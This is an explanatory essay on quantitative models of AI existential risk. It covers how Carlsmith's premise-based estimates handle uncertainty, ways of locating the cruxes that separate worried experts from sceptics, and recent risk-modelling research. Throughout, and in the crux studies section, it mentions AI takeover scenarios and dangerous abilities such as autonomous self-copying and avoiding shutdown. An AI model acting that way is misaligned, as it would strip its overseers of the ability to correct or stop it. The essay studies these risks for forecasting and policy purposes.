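Holden Karnofsky has argued that "success without dignity" is possible, meaning that people could muddle through without a complete plan. A model in which avoiding disaster requires a fixed list of successes would miss this, but a model with a long list of steps towards disaster could leave out other ways for it to happen. Without picking a side, Martin, Chrisman and Englander suggested building a model of each type and comparing them, or shortening Carlsmith's argument to three questions: when AGI arrives, whether alignment is hard, and whether a misaligned system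 takes over. They didn't build either.

Chrisman had raised the issue earlier, in a comment on a post by Michael Cohen, who argued that catastrophe would follow unless one of several things happened. Chrisman wrote that in Carlsmith-style arguments, greater uncertainty about the probabilities lowers both the mean and the median risk, and that inverting the argument raises both. He attributed this to Jensen's inequality, which says that for a curved function, the average of the results differs from the result at the average input. He noticed that Cohen's argument wouldn't show the effect, because any one of the safeguards would be enough to prevent catastrophe. The effect would appear only if several had to succeed together.

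Chrisman's comment was right about the usual direction of the median but wrong about the mean. If one premise's probability is held fixed, the product is a linear function of the other's, so by Jensen's inequality added uncertainty doesn't change the mean when the two are independent. In the later August 2023 article, Chrisman and his co-authors say that the mean is stable, so he seems to have corrected his view by the time they published the model.

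### Why the same arithmetic matters for aliens

Between the comment and the article, Chrisman worked on a problem where adding uncertainty does change the answer. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why humans haven't detected any alien civilisations in a galaxy with so many stars. The Drake equation estimates their number, N, by multiplying seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of habitable planets where life begins, and how long a civilisation stays detectable. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in 2018 that much of the paradox disappears once each factor is given a realistic range of values. Froolow borrowed their method.

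Chrisman and Max Henrion rebuilt the calculation in Analytica for Lumina. In one version, single best guesses give N = 2,000 and practically no chance that humans are alone in the galaxy. With full distributions, the mean of N is about 28 million, but the chance of being alone is 48%. The mean is so high because the galaxy is full of civilisations in a few draws, even though there are none in nearly half of all draws.

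The answer to "are we alone?" depends on how often N falls below 1, so the lower part of the distribution matters directly. Carlsmith's question has no such threshold. Each draw gives a probability of catastrophe, and the overall probability is the average of the draws, so a draw of 0.1% still adds a little risk while a draw of 60% adds a lot.

The 2023 article says that uncertainty raises the chance that humans are alone. But Sandberg and his co-authors also modeled the origin of life in a second way, and in that version uncertainty lowers the chance, from 100% with best guesses to 84% with full distributions. The direction of the effect depends on whether the best guess for the number of civilizations is above or below 1. Lumina also thought both versions used implausibly wide ranges for the origin of life, and two less extreme assumptions gave chances of 17% and 23%.

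### What a single number leaves out

Even if the mean is the right number for a decision, it doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes that analysts report more than a probability. Lohn uses the example of a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank.

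- Belief, the strength of the evidence for a star, is 1/6, because one side definitely has one.
- Plausibility, what remains after removing the evidence against a star, is 4/6, because only two sides definitely don't have one.
- Probability is 1/3 if the hidden sides resemble the visible ones.

The probability depends on that last assumption. Someone who thinks each hidden side is equally likely to be a star or a blank would put it at (1 + 1.5) ÷ 6, or about 42%.

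A 25% probability of AI catastrophe could come from someone with strong evidence on both sides or from someone who knows almost nothing. Lohn would record the first as 0.25 for catastrophe, 0.75 against and no ignorance, and the second as 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance. A policymaker might reasonably fund more research in the second case but not in the first.

Lohn also objects to the usual remedy of replacing a single probability with a distribution, because people rarely have good grounds for choosing its shape. That objection applies to the logit-normal fit, whose shape may have pushed the median well below the reviewers' actual answers.

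But belief and plausibility aren't enough to make a decision. Suppose a $1 ticket pays $4 if the die shows a star. Its average payout is about $0.67 using the belief, $1.33 using the probability and $2.67 using the plausibility. The buyer still needs a rule for choosing between these figures, and a very cautious rule could mean turning down many good bets. Martin, Chrisman and Englander keep the spread until a decision is due and then take its mean. This is better for making decisions, but it fits awkwardly with their remark that no expected utility calculated from an average of such divergent experts would be credible.

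Lohn's measures are also hard to combine across experts. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. If each expert attributes the rest to ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32%. If they attribute it to evidence against catastrophe, the combined belief is 3% or 4.2%, depending on the formula. Lohn acknowledges that the methods can give strange and conflicting results, and that people have had less practice with belief and plausibility than with probability. Asking experts how strong the evidence is on each side still seems worthwhile, since it takes only two extra questions.

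A spread on six premises also doesn't account for premises that nobody has thought of. Grossi (2025) raises this problem in *What are the odds?* about a different model, by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, in which humanity is destroyed only if four layers of protection all fail. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing, the risk is 6.25%. But some oversight methods rely on aligned AI, so they wouldn't work if alignment had already failed. Allowing for this raises Grossi's figure to 9.4%, or to 10.4% if some oversight also depends on a ban on AI research. A modeller who had properly imagined alignment failing would have included this dependence from the start, so the example mostly shows how easy it is to get conditional probabilities wrong.

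Grossi's objection to adding a catch-all layer for unknown ways to survive is harder to answer. The risk halves to about 3.1% if that layer has a 50% chance of failing, but it falls to 0.39% if the layer contains four separate protections that each have a 50% chance of failing. Nobody knows how many protections there are, so Grossi doubts there is a sensible number to enter and concludes that a risk estimate can only be conditional on what the catch-all contains.

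Carlsmith's argument has the opposite gap, because it leaves out other routes to catastrophe. Widening the six distributions can't add those routes. The hope in the 2023 model was that the outside view would partly compensate for unknown problems like this.

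## Can such a model show what the camps disagree about?

When two people get very different results from the 2023 model, they can trace the difference with sensitivity analysis, varying one input at a time to see how much the result changes. The table shows an invented case with three premises instead of six.

| | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Premise 3 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried person | 80% | 90% | 50% | 36% |
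| Sceptic | 80% | 30% | 5% | 1.2% |

The worried person and the sceptic agree about premise 1, so the gap between their risk estimates comes from the other two premises. Dividing the gap between those two is hard because the effect of changing one answer depends on the numbers that multiply it. If the worried person adopts the sceptic's answer to premise 2, the risk falls from 36% to 12%, which closes 69% of the gap in percentage points. If the sceptic adopts the worried person's answer instead, the risk rises from 1.2% to 3.6%, which closes only 7%.

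Logarithms solve this problem by turning multiplication into addition. The worried person's risk is 30 times the sceptic's, with a factor of 3 from premise 2 and a factor of 10 from premise 3. Since log 3 ÷ log 30 is about 0.32, premise 2 accounts for about a third of the gap and premise 3 for about two thirds, regardless of whose numbers we start with.

The same calculation works for two of Carlsmith's reviewers, Lifland and Garfinkel. Their answers multiply to 30% and 0.4%, which differ by a factor of 74. On a log scale, the difficulty of alignment accounts for 37% of the gap, permanent disempowerment for 23%, and the feasibility of APS systems for 18%. Events since then have probably settled the feasibility question. If both reviewers now put it at 100% and kept their other answers, the factor would fall to 34. But Lifland's result would rise to 46% and Garfinkel's to only about 1.4%,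 so agreeing on feasibility would widen the gap between them from 30 to 45 percentage points.

This method works only if both people accept the premises, and it can miss an objection to the whole style of argument. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes an earlier forecasting tournament in which superforecasters agreed with AI experts on many predictions about AI but still thought the risk was much lower. The paper suggests that the reason may be a general scepticism about abstract arguments with many steps. Someone with this scepticism might cut each of Carlsmith's six probabilities by 40%, which would reduce the risk to about a twentieth of the original (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). The log calculation would then attribute an equal share of the gap to each premise. The outside-view sliders are better suited to expressing this kind of doubt, but the sceptic might not think to use them.

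### Which answers would change a decision?

Even a large disagreement may not matter to a decision. Decision analysts measure how much an answer matters by its value of information, the expected gain from learning it before choosing. Suppose a safety programme costs $3 million and prevents a $10 million loss if some premise is true. A funder who gives the premise a 20% chance expects the programme to save only $2 million, so she turns it down. If she could first learn whether the premise was true, she would fund the programme only when it was, and gain $7 million each time. Learning the answer is therefore worth 0.2 × $7 million = $1.4 million on average.

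A second funder thinks the premise has a 40% chance of being true. He would fund the programme straight away, for an average gain of $1 million. Finding out first whether the premise is true would raise his average gain to 0.4 × 7 = $2.8 million, so that information is worth $1.8 million to him. The two funders disagree about whether to fund the programme, but both should be willing to pay up to $1.4 million for research into the premise.

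Suppose the loss is equally likely to be $6 million or $14 million. Even at $14 million, the first funder would expect to save only $2.8 million, so she would turn the programme down either way and would gain nothing by learning the true figure. A sensitivity analysis would still make the size of the loss look important, because her expected saving ranges from $1.2 million to $2.8 million.

The 2023 article reports no value-of-information result and no ranking of cruxes. Users can vary the inputs and compare reviewers, but they must work out for themselves which differences matter. The article lists estimating the value of policies among the benefits of modelling, but describes no policies or costs in its own model. Someone would have to add a decision to the model before it could show which answers are worth getting.

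### Do the experts mean the same thing?

Comparing two people's numbers also assumes that they are answering the same question, which MTAIR's card-sorting exercise was meant to check. The team wanted to know when experts disagreed about an estimate, such as the date of superhuman AI, and when they understood the problem differently, such as whether AI systems will be aligned by default or almost never.

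Participants could add missing terms or put copies of a card in several groups, and an interviewer asked whether others would agree with the grouping. One expert might group "takeover" with hacking, while another might group it with economic competition. If both then gave a probability for Carlsmith's fifth premise, they would probably be estimating the chances of different events.

The team saw no good way to summarise the results except through long qualitative discussion. It also expected a biased sample on questions about specialist ideas such as mesa-optimisers, which are trained systems that pursue goals of their own. People who don't already worry about mesa-optimisers often don't know the term well enough to answer, and even people who know it disagree about what it means.

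The card-sorting exercise doesn't seem to have gone beyond the team's own trials. The 2023 article reports no card sorting with outside experts, and the model's expert estimates came from Open Philanthropy's reviews instead. The PIBBSS workshop then ran into the kind of confusion over terms that card sorting might have revealed.

### The oil platform precedent

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* uses a case from California as its main evidence that a model can settle a bitter dispute. Oil companies, environmental groups, fishermen and government agencies had argued for decades about what to do with old oil platforms off the coast. The paper reports that 20 of 22 organisations agreed on one plan after an Analytica model refocused the discussion, and that the state legislature then passed it into law almost unanimously.

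The published analysis, *A Multi-Attribute Decision Analysis for Decommissioning Offshore Oil and Gas Platforms* (Henrion, Bernstein and Swamy, 2015), is more cautious. It reports a "near consensus" but gives no count of organisations. Henrion founded Lumina and Swamy worked there, so this too is the company's account of its own project.

The leases for the 27 platforms required the operators to remove them completely, at an expected cost of $1.09 billion. The main alternative was to cut each platform off 85 feet below the surface and leave the rest as an artificial reef, which would save about $500 million and preserve most of the marine life. The model compared the two options on eight attributes, including cost, air quality, fish production and strict compliance with the leases. Users chose how much weight to give each attribute.

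Henrion and colleagues then ran a sensitivity analysis for Harmony, the largest platform, moving each weight from its minimum to its maximum while holding the others fixed. Only the weight on strict compliance could change the recommendation from partial to complete removal. Uncertainty about the cost of the work hardly affected the result. Partial removal came out best for every platform when compliance had no weight, and complete removal came out best for every platform when compliance counted as much as cost. This is a good example of using a model to find a crux, which here was a value judgement about how much strict compliance matters.

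It is less clear that the model produced the agreement. Most stakeholders seemed to care less about compliance than about cost and the environment, especially if some of the savings went to ocean conservation. So the law, signed in September 2010, split the savings between the operators and a public conservation fund. That gave several parties a reason to support the plan whether or not the model had changed their minds. Some local environmental groups still objected that excusing companies from the full clean-up would encourage more drilling elsewhere. The agreement had also been tested little in practice by 2015, when no platform had a confirmed decommissioning date.

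The AI dispute is harder for two reasons. The platform analysts could check cost estimates against 40 past decommissioning projects and use surveys of the fish, but nobody has a record of past AI takeovers. The platform dispute was also mostly about values, so a compromise could give each side part of what it wanted. Carlsmith's reviewers disagree mainly about what will happen, and sharing out money won't change a sceptic's estimate of how hard alignment is. The platform case would be a closer precedent if the AI model compared policies, such as requiring outside tests before a system's release, because people with different estimates can sometimes support the same policy.

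### Asking the camps for their cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two studies that test more directly whether people can find their cruxes about AI risk. Neither used Analytica, so they test the idea behind the 2023 model, not the model itself.

The first, described in the institute's 2024 report *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, they read, argued and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds, usually by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. The table gives each group's median answers.

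| | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The worried group's median fell by five points, but three of the six members who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release, rather than because of the sceptics' arguments.

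The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair by 5.35%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 probably makes a positive finding more likely than it seemed in 2023, though breaking into a company's systems is different from avoiding shutdown.

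Even a very informative question can have an expected reduction of zero, so a reduction of 5% is not necessarily a failure. Suppose a worried person at 25% and a sceptic at 1% both give some finding a 50% chance. If it happens, they move to 35% and 1.8%. If it doesn't, they move to 15% and 0.2%. The gap becomes either 33.2 or 14.8 points, which averages to 24, the same as before. The expected gap can shrink only if the two people give the finding different probabilities. The small figure therefore suggests that different expectations about the questions tested explain little of the dispute, though the evidence could still bring the camps much closer once it arrives.

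Timing explains more of the disagreement. Both groups thought powerful AI was very likely by 2100, but the sceptics expected it to take centuries longer to displace humans. Their estimates of the risk of severe harm over 1,000 years were also much closer, although that question covered more outcomes, including large falls in population or well-being. Users of the 2023 model could easily miss a disagreement like this, because they enter probabilities for one date at a time. Two people who disagree about timing would seem to disagree about several premises. They could check by entering their answers for 2070 and then for the year 3000 to see whether the gap closes.

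The groups also differed in general outlook. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and put little trust in long theoretical arguments. The worried participants reasoned from what has often happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds, and evidence of that kind is hard to represent as a premise about AI.

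For the second study, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight sceptical superforecasters, who had also taken part in the first study, spent about a minute on each question, then longer on a selection of them.

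Forecasting researchers use "value of information" for the expected change in a belief, with no decision involved. One common version measures uncertainty about a yes-or-no question by its entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Suppose someone puts the risk at 25% and considers a yes-or-no question. A "yes", which has a 20% chance, would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. The entropy is 0.81 now and would average 0.77 after the answer, so the question would remove about 5% of the uncertainty on average.

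On this scale, the interview questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Even so, the highest score was low, at 6.34%, for the question of whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffectual. The best question for 2030, at 3.55%, was whether AI systems would shut many people out of things like their money, elections or the internet. The best popular question scored 0.28%.

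With eight forecasters, one person's strong view could move a question far up the ranking, and every question had at least one forecaster who learned little or nothing from it. McCaslin and colleagues also asked five people who knew the worried experts well to predict which questions those experts would find informative, but their predictions were poor. A question about AI systems making purchases autonomously, which both the sceptics and these five had ranked in the bottom half, came second among the experts' 2030 questions. Anyone building a model of the dispute should probably ask each camp for its cruxes instead of guessing them.

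The interviews took a lot of work, and language models might eventually do some of it. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, asked eight models to propose cruxes for 293 questions on the prediction market Polymarket, then measured how far the market price moved when each crux resolved. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did only slightly better than a baseline that used random timing. Crux scores had a correlation of 0.90 with general ability, so today's models would probably score higher. But the method needs a market that reacts within days, and a market on human extinction by 2100 would be a poor guide because nobody could collect on a "yes" bet.

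### Risk modelling in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has moved towards risks where estimates can be checked against data. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe the field as "still in its infancy" and apply their method to cyberattacks. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. Experts first estimate these without AI, then estimate how much an AI system with a given benchmark score would change them. Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' ranges, as in the 2023 model.

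Murray and colleagues argue that disagreements are easier to locate when people use numbers instead of words like "significantly". Numbers also make some mistakes visible. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in annual cyber damage and no rise appears, its builders know the model needs fixing. Carlsmith's later premises cannot be checked each year in this way.

Researchers still don't agree on what kind of model to build. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, lists influence diagrams as one option alongside Bayesian networks, fault trees and event trees. The EU's code of practice for advanced AI calls for developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define it. Most current models, including the 2023 model, treat their inputs as independent, partly because modelling correlations takes so much work. Five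 inputs have 10 pairs that might be correlated, Carlsmith's six have 15, and ten have 45.

Validation is harder still, because the catastrophes these models describe haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest sensitivity analysis as a partial substitute. If the result barely changes when an input varies widely, an error in that input matters less. The analysis can show where a model is fragile, but a model with stable results may still omit the most important route to catastrophe.

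They also recommend building several models with different assumptions and treating any difference in the results as a clue to which assumptions matter. The 2023 authors proposed, but did not build, a similar comparison between a model in which catastrophe requires many steps and one in which survival does. Two models might give very different estimates of the damage and still rank three safeguards in the same order, which could be enough for a policymaker choosing among the safeguards. The 2023 model would need to include some safeguards before anyone could use it this way.
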